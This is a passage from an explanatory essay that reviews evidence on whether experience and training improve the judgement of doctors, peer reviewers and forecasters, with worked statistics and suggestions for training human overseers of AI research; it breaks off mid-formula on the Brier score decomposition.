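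Older doctors also trained under older standards. A doctor who graduated in 1965 has more experience than one who graduated in 1995, but she learned medicine before evidence-based guidelines became common. If the difference comes from when doctors trained (a cohort effect), today's young doctors may keep their advantage as they get older.

Later evidence is much less discouraging. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) reviewed studies published after Choudhry and colleagues finished their search.

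| Association between experience and quality | Studies up to June 2004 | Studies from June 2004 to November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, at least in part | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| None | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Negative, at least in part | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| Rises, then falls | 2 (3%) | not a separate category |

A cohort effect might account for some of the change, because by 2020 many experienced doctors had trained with guidelines, but the later review also used a broader definition of quality. Experience most clearly improved safety, especially in surgery, and there was no firm evidence that it improved other kinds of quality.

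### Hospital doctors and their patients' deaths

Experienced doctors may get the sickest patients, which would make their care look worse than it is. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, dealt with this by studying hospitalists, who treat only people admitted to hospital and usually work in shifts. Patients get whichever hospitalist is on duty when they arrive, so the assignment of patients to doctors within a hospital is close to random.

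Researchers analysed 736,537 admissions under 18,854 hospitalists. After adjustment, 10.8% of patients with doctors under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 11.1% of those with doctors in their forties, 11.3% with doctors in their fifties and 12.1% with doctors aged 60 or older. If the doctor's age caused the difference between the youngest and oldest groups, moving 77 patients from the oldest doctors to the youngest would prevent one death.

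Among doctors who treated more than about 200 hospital patients a year, patient mortality did not vary with the doctor's age. Among those who treated fewer than 90, a patient's odds of death rose by 19% with every ten years of the doctor's age. Regular practice may preserve skill, but doctors whose skills are declining may also choose to see fewer patients, or their hospitals may encourage them to.

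Tsugawa and colleagues could not rule out a cohort effect either. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many of the older doctors had probably started in primary care. Ageing itself is another possible explanation, since *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* notes that older people find it harder to retrieve what they know and to learn new skills. For these reasons, the results of 65-year-old doctors are a poor guide to whether a researcher with ten years of experience judges better than one with two.

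### Surgery and the number of operations

Tsugawa later led a study of 45,826 surgeons, in which older surgeons' patients were slightly less likely to die. Of the patients whose surgeons were 60 or over, 6.3% died, compared with 6.6% of those whose surgeons were under 40. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers suggested more supervision for surgeons who have just finished residency.

Other evidence on surgeons' age is inconsistent. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 studies and found that older surgeons generally had lower patient mortality, while in non-surgical care the limited evidence favoured younger doctors. But *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* pooled studies and found that patient mortality was 14% higher for older surgeons than for middle-aged ones. Part of the problem is that the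 surgical studies Heybati and colleagues reviewed defined "older" differently, with minimum ages ranging from 45 to 65.

The number of operations a surgeon has done is a better guide to patients' results than years of experience. Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgeons get better with experience, study shows* reports on a review of 57 studies, 44 of which linked more operations to better results. Eleven linked better results to more years of experience, and some found that the benefit of extra years levelled off.

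In *The Surgical Learning Curve for Prostate Cancer Control After Radical Prostatectomy* (2007), Andrew Vickers and colleagues followed 7,765 men whose prostates had been removed by 72 surgeons. The chance of the cancer returning within five years was 17.9% for patients whose surgeon had done 10 of these operations before, and 10.7% for patients whose surgeon had done 250. Experience beyond 250 operations made little difference.

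Surgeons can't have learned this mainly by waiting five years for each result. They get earlier signs of how an operation went, such as bleeding, and within days or weeks a pathologist reports whether cancer cells reach the edge of the removed tissue. Vickers and colleagues didn't test which of these signs taught the surgeons, but a surgeon who can use them gets feedback much sooner than if she waited for the final outcome.

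### Radiology and the missing half of the feedback

Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer can raise a false alarm or miss a cancer. A woman they call back has further tests, so they can learn fairly soon that an alarm was false. A missed cancer may not appear for a year or more, perhaps at another hospital, and the radiologist may never hear about it.

If radiologists learn from feedback, practice should reduce false alarms more than missed cancers, and the evidence fits this. *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States* (Diana Buist and colleagues, 2011) found that radiologists who read more mammograms a year raised fewer false alarms but detected a similar share of cancers. *When Radiologists Perform Best* (Diana Miglioretti and colleagues, 2009) found that radiologists' false alarms fell most in their first three years after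 residency. Those who had done an extra fellowship in breast imaging showed no learning curve, because they performed well from their first year. They may have chosen the fellowship because they were already good at the work, but they could also have learned during the fellowship, when someone was checking their readings.

Britain's breast screening programme uses test sets to give radiologists some of the feedback they otherwise lack. They read difficult past cases with known outcomes, then see which cancers they missed.

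### Psychotherapists who could see their results

Mental health professionals have a harder time learning from their cases. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians who made judgments such as diagnoses and forecasts of how patients would do. Clinicians with more education or experience were only slightly more accurate, with an effect size of 0.12. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the group with more education or experience would be more accurate than one from the other group about 53% of the time.

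When a study compares different clinicians, a cohort effect is always possible. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), by Simon Goldberg (not the Goldberg who modelled clinical psychologists in 1970), Rousmaniere and colleagues, avoided this problem by following the same therapists over time. It used 18 years of records from an American university's counselling centre, covering 170 therapists, for an average of 4.7 years each, and 6,591 patients, who had filled in a symptom questionnaire before every session.

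The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. But therapists' results got slightly worse, by 0.012 standard deviations a year, which would mean one fewer success among 148 patients. Results trended upward for about 39% of the therapists. As therapists gained experience, fewer patients left after one or two sessions, so they may have learned to keep people in therapy without learning to help them more. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2022 study that also largely found no link between experience and outcomes.

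These therapists had feedback, since they could look at their patients' scores at any time. However, patients differ so much that the scores can't teach a therapist much about her methods. Suppose she tries a new technique that really does raise the average improvement by 0.3 standard deviations, nearly a third of the usual benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, she would need roughly

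n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.10² ÷ 0.3² = 211

patients treated in each way, where 1.10 is the standard deviation of patients' improvement in the study. The therapists had an average of 39 patients each in the data. Nor do the scores tell a therapist what she should have said instead.

Structured practice may help more than experience alone. Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *The role of deliberate practice*, found that therapists' years of experience did not predict their clients' results, but time spent deliberately working on therapeutic skills did. That analysis included only 17 therapists, and those who practised most may have been better to begin with. James, Saxon and Barkham (2024), in *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*, describe an English service that first changed how it managed care and then gave practitioners individual feedback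 based on deliberate practice. They conclude that this is a feasible way to improve outcomes and reduce differences between practitioners, but a case study of one service can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

### Practice to a fixed standard

Simulation lets doctors practise on a mannequin or a computer before they touch a patient. William McGaghie and colleagues compared it with traditional training in *Does Simulation-Based Medical Education With Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results Than Traditional Clinical Education?* (2011). They combined 14 studies of 633 learners, who were practising skills such as keyhole surgery and inserting a catheter into a large vein. The correlation between type of training and performance was 0.71 in favour of simulation. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to an effect size of

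d = 2 × 0.71 ÷ √(1 − 0.71²) = 2.0

or two standard deviations. Few educational methods have effects anywhere near this large. It helps that the skills were specific and that instructors could break them into steps and check each one. McGaghie's team had also developed some of the programmes it reviewed, and an effect on a skills test need not be as large for patients.

One of those programmes did seem to help patients. Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues trained residents in catheter insertion through mastery learning, in which everybody practises until they reach a fixed standard, however long it takes. In *Use of Simulation-Based Education to Reduce Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections* (2009), they report that infections in one intensive care unit fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use after the trained residents arrived. A comparison unit in the same hospital averaged 5.0. The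 residents were not randomly assigned to training, but the fall was large and the skill is obviously connected with infection.

A written case can also influence doctors' decisions without a simulator. In a randomised study from 2026, *Impact of a structured case report on self-reported responses*, some doctors read a case report before saying how they would handle simulated emergencies. In every clinical area, the report affected the answers of doctors with up to five years of experience. It made a significant difference to 3 of 25 answers among those with 6 to 15 years, and to none among those with more. Senior doctors may have already known the lesson or been less willing to change their minds. The comparison by seniority was exploratory, and we can't tell from the answers whether real patients would have done better.

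### What a research apprenticeship could borrow

Medical skills improve most where doctors can soon see clearly what went wrong, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Supervisors could arrange similar feedback for some research tasks.

Graded independence would be easy to apply to research training. Lena's supervisor could check her interpretation of every result until she got, say, 45 out of 50 right, and then check only a sample. He could keep reviewing her choice of problems for years, just as a resident may operate alone on an appendix but not on a liver.

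Mastery learning would work for errors that an instructor can plant. The instructor could hide a mistake, such as test questions leaked into the training data, in each of a hundred research reports and have future overseers practise until they found nine out of ten. Mastery learning would not work for choosing a research programme, because no instructor has the correct answers. It might also leave overseers unprepared for errors nobody thought to plant.

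Early signs of success are harder to rely on in research than in surgery. Surgeons can rely on the pathologist's report because other people have followed thousands of patients and recorded how often cancer returns when it reaches the edge of the removed tissue. Hardly anyone has tracked the outcomes of research programmes in this way. Lena may feel encouraged when her method works on a small model, but she doesn't know how often such methods still work on a large one.

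Research also changes faster than the human body. A surgeon's 250th prostate operation is much like the first, but an alignment researcher may be studying a different kind of AI system after two years. Like the doctors in Choudhry and colleagues' review, she has to keep replacing what she learned in training.

*Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* reports a trial of a task quite close to an overseer's. Physicians read summaries of studies, some of which claimed more than the results supported. Older physicians were worse at assessing the summaries. Those who had led research projects were better at recognising overstated conclusions, but also tended to be too critical of accurate summaries. Their experience may have made them more suspicious in general, rather than better at telling good work from bad.

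## Do experience and training make scientists better judges of research?

Scientists judge one another's work mainly through peer review, in which a journal, conference or funding agency asks researchers to assess a paper or proposal. Many researchers do this for decades with little or no training. Reviewing resembles part of an overseer's job.

Journal editors seldom find out whether they were right to reject a paper. Most studies of reviewers have therefore used other measures, such as how often reviewers agree or how highly editors rate their reports.

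### How much reviewers agree

Two reviewers who reject most papers will often agree even if they choose at random. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if reviewers agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree.

Suppose Lena and her colleague Omar review the same 100 papers, and each accepts 25. They both accept 10 and both reject 60, so they agree on 70. But two people who each picked 25 papers at random would agree on 62.5 on average, because 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.20. Omar rejects 15 of the 25 papers Lena accepts.

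Real reviewers agree about as little as this. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a combined analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing that found a kappa of 0.17. Decisions at large AI conferences may be somewhat more consistent. Wen and colleagues cite agreement of 75.8% at NeurIPS in 2021, which would be a kappa of about 0.35 if reviewers accepted a quarter of the papers.

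Low agreement doesn't prove that each reviewer's judgment is worthless. Suppose half of all papers are sound, each reviewer is right with probability p, and reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Chance agreement is 0.5, and the formula simplifies to

κ = (2p − 1)²

Reviewers with a kappa of 0.17 could still each be right about 71% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 79% of the time. But if reviewers share a prejudice, such as a liking for complicated mathematics, they will agree more often without being right more often. Their accuracy would then be below 71%, and kappa alone can't show how far below.

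### Do experienced reviewers write better reviews?

Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every review they receive from 1 to 5. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) used these ratings to find out what good reviewers have in common. They surveyed 306 of the journal's reviewers about their background and compared their answers with the ratings of 2,856 reviews written over four years.

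Most of the qualifications an editor might look for made no difference to the quality of reviews. Professors did no better than junior staff, and reviewers who had led a funded project did no better than those who hadn't. Formal training in assessing research, which 57% of the reviewers had, didn't help either. After adjustment for other characteristics, people who had reviewed grant applications had 1.89 times the odds of writing an acceptable review, and members of editorial boards had 1.79 times the odds of writing an excellent review rather than a satisfactory one. But each advantage appeared in only one of these two comparisons, and members of research ethics committees did worse in both.

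Even combined, these characteristics were nearly useless for choosing reviewers. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a model using all of them would have identified the acceptable one about 52% of the time.

Reviewers within ten years of finishing their training did slightly better than those who had finished earlier. Callaham and Tercier call relative youth a significant predictor in their abstract but don't include it among the adjusted results they describe. Earlier studies make the finding more believable. At the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, reviewers under 40 and those trained in statistics or epidemiology wrote better reviews, although these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation. Another study found that reviewers under 40 from top universities did best. A third, from 1983, found the largest share of poor reviews among high-ranking researchers known as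 leaders in their field.

As with doctors, these differences could be a cohort effect. But *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) cites an analysis from *Annals* that followed the same reviewers over time and found that their scores fell by about 0.04 points a year. The decline is tiny, but if reviewers improved with practice, we would expect their scores to rise.

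These studies provide little evidence about complete beginners. The reviewers in the 2007 study had finished their medical training an average of 15.7 years earlier, and the journal had stopped using people who regularly wrote bad reviews. Only about 7% of the reviews were unacceptable. Experience could matter a great deal in the first few years and still make no visible difference in a group like this.

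The ratings also measure how useful a review is to the editor, which isn't the same as whether its verdict is correct. A reviewer could score well with a clear, detailed and polite report that recommends publishing a false result.

### Senior editors and junior researchers

Gong and colleagues compared senior and junior judges on the same task. They collected 120 management studies published after June 2025, 30 from each of four journal tiers, and turned each into a short pitch. Judges had to say which tier each study came from, so their answers could be scored without relying on anyone's opinion. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

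| Judges | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 48 journal editors and editorial board members | 36.2% | 41.6% |
| 174 doctoral students and postdocs | 31.7% | 40.8% |

The majority votes leave out ties, so they cover 89 pitches for the editors and 103 for the junior researchers. The juniors had the advantage of more ratings per pitch, about 21 compared with the editors' three. But when Gong and colleagues randomly drew smaller groups of juniors to match the size of the editors' panels, the two groups were still indistinguishable.

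The editors' individual lead of 4.5 points may be real. A rough 95% confidence interval, which treats every rating as independent, runs from about −1 to 10 points. The comparison also slightly favoured the juniors, because Gong and colleagues dropped juniors who had spent less than a minute on each pitch but kept all the editors. Even so, the editors were at most modestly better at this task than the juniors.

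The editors hardly agreed with one another either. Their kappa was 0.047, so two editors would have chosen the same tier about 29% of the time if they used all four tiers equally. They agreed more on the rough order of the pitches, scoring 0.307 on a measure that treats neighbouring tiers as a smaller disagreement. So some of the low agreement came from editors' different standards for what counts as "top" or "good".

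Gong and colleagues found that career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, at least for the editors, because each judged only eight pitches. An editor whose true accuracy was 36% would get between one and five right about 94% of the time. Some editors could therefore be considerably better than others, but scores this noisy would not reliably identify them.

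AI models did much better after training on past papers. Gong and colleagues trained a small model on 4,479 other management pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier, and it then classified 59.2% of the test pitches correctly. Eleven general-purpose models from early 2026 averaged 31.1% without this training, although their instructions included criteria for judging originality and usefulness.

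### What a journal's tier can show

The study scored answers by where a paper had been published, not by how good it was. The pitches contained only the research question and the theory behind it. Gong and colleagues had removed the methods and results, which often determine whether a paper gets into a top journal. If Lena proposes a study of whether praise makes employees work harder, it could end up in a top journal if she runs a large experiment in fifty companies, or in a minor one if she surveys her students. An editor who reads only the question can't know which it will be.

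The missing information limits how high anyone could score, but it can't fully explain the editors' results. The trained model scored 59.2% on the same pitches, so the pitches contained clues to the tier that the editors failed to use.

Those clues may have little to do with merit, since the model could have learned which topics and styles of theory are currently in fashion at top journals. Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation because the models scored near chance before this training, even though the text they had already been trained on probably included plenty about which journals are prestigious. But a model would also need labelled examples to learn which fashions go with which tier, so the argument isn't decisive. A version trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, against 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. Either standards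 or fashions had changed, and an editor whose sense of the field formed ten years ago might have the same trouble.

The editors were also right about some pitches that the models got wrong. On the 89 pitches where the editors reached a clear majority, either that majority or a pair of trained models was right 77.5% of the time, well above what either achieved alone.

### Predicting experiments and replications

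An experiment's result is a better test of judgment than a journal's tier. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how much effort online workers would put into pressing two keys in turn. The experiment had 15 versions with different incentives, such as higher pay or a contribution to charity.

The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. But experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or more experience of similar experiments were no more accurate than the others. Experts as a group predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts, yet they were no better at ranking the 15 incentives by effectiveness, which is mainly what someone choosing an incentive would need.

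People can also predict, to some extent, whether findings will replicate. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects in which researchers bet on whether 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The final market prices predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) gave plain descriptions of 27 social science findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology, who predicted correctly 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67% when the descriptions included the strength of the original evidence.

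The markets combined many researchers' opinions, while the 59% is an average for individuals, so the gap doesn't measure what a doctorate adds. But laypeople evidently had some success by asking whether a claim was plausible and how strong the evidence for it was. An overseer could fairly quickly learn to ask both questions.

Researchers did worse at picking the better of two AI research ideas. In a study by Wen and colleagues, panels drawn from a group of 25 researchers, who averaged 18.6 papers each, did no better than chance. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, which may be less than they would spend choosing a project of their own. Wen and colleagues report that mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled people.

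Averaging could have hidden one or two people with excellent judgment. To check, Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate of the five researchers on each topic after seeing the results, and these researchers were right on 60% of the pairs. But each topic had only about nine pairs, and if five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would be right on about 69% on average. The 60% is therefore no evidence that some of the researchers were better judges than others.

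Wen and colleagues trained an AI model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right on 29 (64.4%) of the 45 pairs that the panels had judged, compared with 22 for the panels. With so few pairs, the size of its lead is uncertain. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, its accuracy was 77%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy, 77.1%, for a much smaller model trained on comparisons from public leaderboards.

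### Where expertise does help

Expertise in a proposal's topic seems to help more than seniority. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) studied the committees that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Li counted reviewers as related to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's earlier work, and judged the quality of applications by the publications and citations that followed.

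Reviewers with a connection to an applicant's field were better at telling strong applications in that field from weak ones. They also gave its applicants better chances than the quality of their proposals justified. Li estimated that the reviewers' extra information improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. If NIH had excluded these reviewers, it might have made fairer decisions but funded somewhat worse research.

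This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' finding that familiarity with a topic didn't help. But NIH reviewers read the full application, including the proposed methods, and a specialist's knowledge may be most useful for judging those details. Li also had tens of thousands of applications, enough to detect an effect that a study of 48 editors with eight pitches each would miss. However, later citations partly reflect attention, and specialists may be good at predicting what other specialists will cite.

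Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found another benefit of specialised knowledge. They combined two trials at a Spanish medical journal that had added a statistician to the usual reviewers of some papers. The final versions of those papers scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on how well they reported their research. The scale did not measure how sound the research was, and both trials came from the same team. Still, adding a statistician had a larger effect than any of the training for ordinary reviewers that Bruce and colleagues examined.

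### Short courses for reviewers

In the largest trial of reviewer training, Sara Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned 609 *BMJ* reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-study package, or no training. Over the following months, the journal sent them three papers containing deliberate errors.

In a trial, reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine major errors in a paper after training, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in scientific publishing, reports that reviewers who studied alone also wrote slightly better reviews, but the difference was too small to matter to an editor. It also reports that no sign of a benefit remained six months after the training.

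The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. All the test papers were flawed, so rejecting them may have been right. But without some sound papers, the trial can't show whether training made reviewers better at finding faults or just harsher. A course that taught overseers by planting errors in reports would have the same problem unless some of the reports were sound.

Houry and colleagues thought that one-to-one help might work better. Between 2006 and 2010, they randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals* to receive either the usual written instructions or the same instructions plus a mentor from the journal's best reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, the mentor reviewed the same paper and the two were supposed to discuss it.

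The 24 mentored reviewers scored an average of 3.5 out of 5 and the 22 others scored 3.4 (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.4 to 0.6). Researchers at the *BMJ* have treated a difference of 0.4 points on a similar scale as enough to matter to an editor, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The mentoring was also light. The pairs were in touch only 2.6 times on average over the three reviews, and nobody had trained the mentors.

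Bruce and colleagues combined these two trials with two others in which editors sent reviewers ratings of their work. Across the four trials and 616 reviewers, training had no clear effect on the quality of reviews. The results varied a lot between trials, and many reviewers dropped out. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, includes ten trials and concludes that training may make little or no difference. Cochrane has low confidence in most of this evidence. The review estimates that training improved the quality of reviews in the *BMJ* trial by 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.33. A modest benefit is still possible, but a day's training is unlikely to produce a large one.

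Houry and colleagues suggest that training fails because reviewers get little feedback, and get it long after they have finished thinking about the paper. Reviewers at *Annals* eventually see the other reviews and the editor's decision, from which they can learn whether others agreed with them but not whether they were right.

### What can people learn quickly?

Brief training seems to work when it teaches something specific. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, made an 11-minute video explaining the nine-point scale that NIH reviewers use. They randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch it or not, then asked them what score a proposal should get if, for example, it was strong but had numerous minor weaknesses. Those who watched the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, and the others 35%. They also agreed with each other more, at 0.89 against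 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The professors didn't read any proposals, and the descriptions came word for word from the scale's official definitions. The video therefore taught them what the numbers mean, not how to recognise a weakness. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues, 2022) counts this training among the successful ways to make reviews more reliable, which is fair if "reliable" means only that people use the scale in the same way.

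The experienced reviewers in Sattler and colleagues' study had served on an average of 19 review panels. They said they knew the scale much better than the beginners did, but they were no more accurate. Years of using the scale had apparently not taught them its definitions, probably because nobody had told them when they used it wrongly.

Beginners can also learn to check whether a paper reports everything it should. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained early-career researchers using an online tool identified inadequate reporting in clinical trial reports more accurately than the journals' usual process. A checklist covers much of this work, such as checking whether the paper explains how patients were assigned to treatments, but reviewers could not use it to judge whether the study was worth doing.

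### Longer courses and selection by trial

A longer course may do more than a one-day workshop. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) followed 80 doctoral students in Berlin through an 18-week course with 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops. In the workshops, small groups reviewed papers that the *BMJ* was considering. An experienced editor worked with each group and was supposed to tell them later what the other reviewers had said and what the journal had decided.

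Each student reviewed one paper alone before the course and another afterwards. Two *BMJ* editors rated the reviews without knowing which came first. The average rating rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5, about half a standard deviation. Of the 78 students who finished, 46 improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 got worse.

The study had no control group, so other courses or the students' own research could have caused some of the improvement. Rohmann and colleagues think this effect was small, because students who had already reviewed more papers did no better before the course. This is further evidence that reviewing a few papers without guidance teaches little. However, only about a third of the students had reviewed any papers, and those students had typically reviewed two.

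The students' confidence in their ability to review rose from 2.5 to 3.9 out of 5, or about 1.3 standard deviations, more than twice the improvement in their reviews. They still didn't match the journal's own reviewers. The editor in charge gave the top mark to 6% of the students and 30% of the journal's reviewers, though 71% of the students got a 4 or a 5. If the gain was real and lasts, 24 hours of teaching and a few months of practice brought many beginners to a standard that a leading journal finds useful.

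Choosing the right beginners may work as well as training them. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main AI conferences. The researchers invited master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates to review one of 19 unpublished papers. Of the 134 who submitted a review, they chose 52 whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them, including the papers' authors in most cases.

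The 52 then reviewed for the conference itself. Most of them wouldn't have met its usual requirements for publications and reviewing experience. A senior researcher was available to answer their questions, and the organisers sent them examples and pointed out common mistakes. The senior reviewers who ran the process rated the newcomers' reviews at 2.26 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.08 for those of the 3,012 regular reviewers. The newcomers also wrote longer reviews and more often revised them after reading the authors' reply.

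Stelmakh and colleagues can't say how much of this came from selection and how much from the guidance. The newcomers may also have tried harder because they had just won a place. Still, a single trial review seems to have been a better way to find good reviewers than a list of publications. An organisation that needs overseers could test candidates on a sample of the work, such as reviewing a report with known flaws, before deciding whom to train.

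### Why does experience seem to add so little?

One explanation is that experience adds little after the first few years because reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. The small decline at *Annals* fits this, and so do the grant reviewers who had used the NIH scale on many panels without learning it. But nearly everyone in these studies had done some research. Hoogeveen's laypeople hadn't, but they judged short descriptions in plain language, not technical papers. The evidence suggests that twenty years of research may be little better than five for judging other people's work, but it doesn't show that someone with no research experience could do it.

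Poor measurement could also hide real skill. Bruce and colleagues found no trial that checked whether the papers reviewers wanted to reject were actually worse. A senior scientist might identify a fatal flaw in a two-line review and get a low rating because the review doesn't help the authors. She might also recognise an important idea published in a minor journal, and lose a point for it in a study like Gong and colleagues'. However, poor measurement can't explain why rank and citations made no difference to accuracy in DellaVigna and Pope's study, which compared forecasts with actual results.

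The outcomes of new experiments are partly unpredictable, however good a person's judgment. In the study by Sehwag and colleagues, even specialists got most questions in their own narrow fields wrong. But research outcomes are at least somewhat predictable, because the AI models trained on past cases did better than people given the same descriptions, and so did the betting markets on replication. In terms of the lens model, the cues are more valid than the experts' results suggest, and the experts probably weight them wrongly.

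A likely reason is that the models had seen far more results. Wen and colleagues' model learned from 6,000 pairs of ideas with known winners, while a researcher may see a few dozen such comparisons in her own work, mostly involving ideas she already believed in. None of the trials of reviewer training gave people comparable practice. Lena could read two ideas from an old paper, write down which she expects to win, and immediately check the published result. At nine minutes a pair, she could judge 194 pairs in about 29 hours, which is enough to detect a hit rate of 60%.

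## How much can a short course improve forecasting?

A course of less than an hour has made people somewhat better at predicting world events, although a day's training did little to improve journal reviewers' work. The evidence comes mainly from forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for events such as resignations and missile tests, and the organisers score every forecast once the outcome is known.

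### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines it as

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

Suppose Lena and Omar each forecast three events.

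| Event | Happened? | Lena's forecast | Lena's score | Omar's forecast | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes a budget by June | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| The central bank cuts interest rates by June | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| The president resigns by June | No | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.27 |

Omar did better on two of the three questions but has the worse average, because squaring the error makes the penalty for a confident mistake very large. If he had said 50% every time, he would have scored 0.25.

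Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Lena believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100%, her expected score is worse, at 0.30.

The tournament that tested short courses used an older version of the score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". This doubles the numbers, so the worst possible score is 2 and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

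### The Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between five university groups. The Good Judgment Project won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them during the competition. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers until a question closed.

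In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a course on probability, a course on imagining scenarios, or no course. The courses took about 45 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, alone while seeing other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. All the volunteers had a university degree and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education, so they were not typical beginners.

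The probability course taught people to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. In 2011, for example, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, because such clashes had occurred in roughly a fifth of four-month periods, and they lowered the figure as the weeks passed. The course also taught people to average estimates from different sources, such as polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence.

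By the third year, the researchers had expanded the advice into a list with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW:

- **C**omparison classes: find similar past events and their base rate.
- **H**unt for the right information.
- **A**djust and update forecasts as news arrives.
- **M**athematical and statistical models: use them where they exist.
- **P**ost-mortem analysis: go back over forecasts after the result.
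- **S**elect the right questions to answer (in the fourth year, the right amount of effort for each).
- **K**now the power players and their preferences.
- **N**orms and protocols of institutions.
- **O**ther perspectives.
- **W**ildcards, accidents and other surprises.

Even this longer version took no more than an hour.

### How much the course helped

The trained forecasters did better in all four years. The table covers the probability course and people who worked alone. The effect sizes are calculated from the project's figures, which adjust for question difficulty.

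| Year | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.28 |

A 10% improvement in score reflects only a small change in the forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave a 54% chance to what happened would score 0.42, and someone who always gave it 56% would score about 0.38. But an effect size of about half a standard deviation is large for 45 minutes of work, and several times what *BMJ* reviewers gained from a full day of training.

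The researchers then asked whether the trained forecasters had become better calibrated or better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score can separate the two:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

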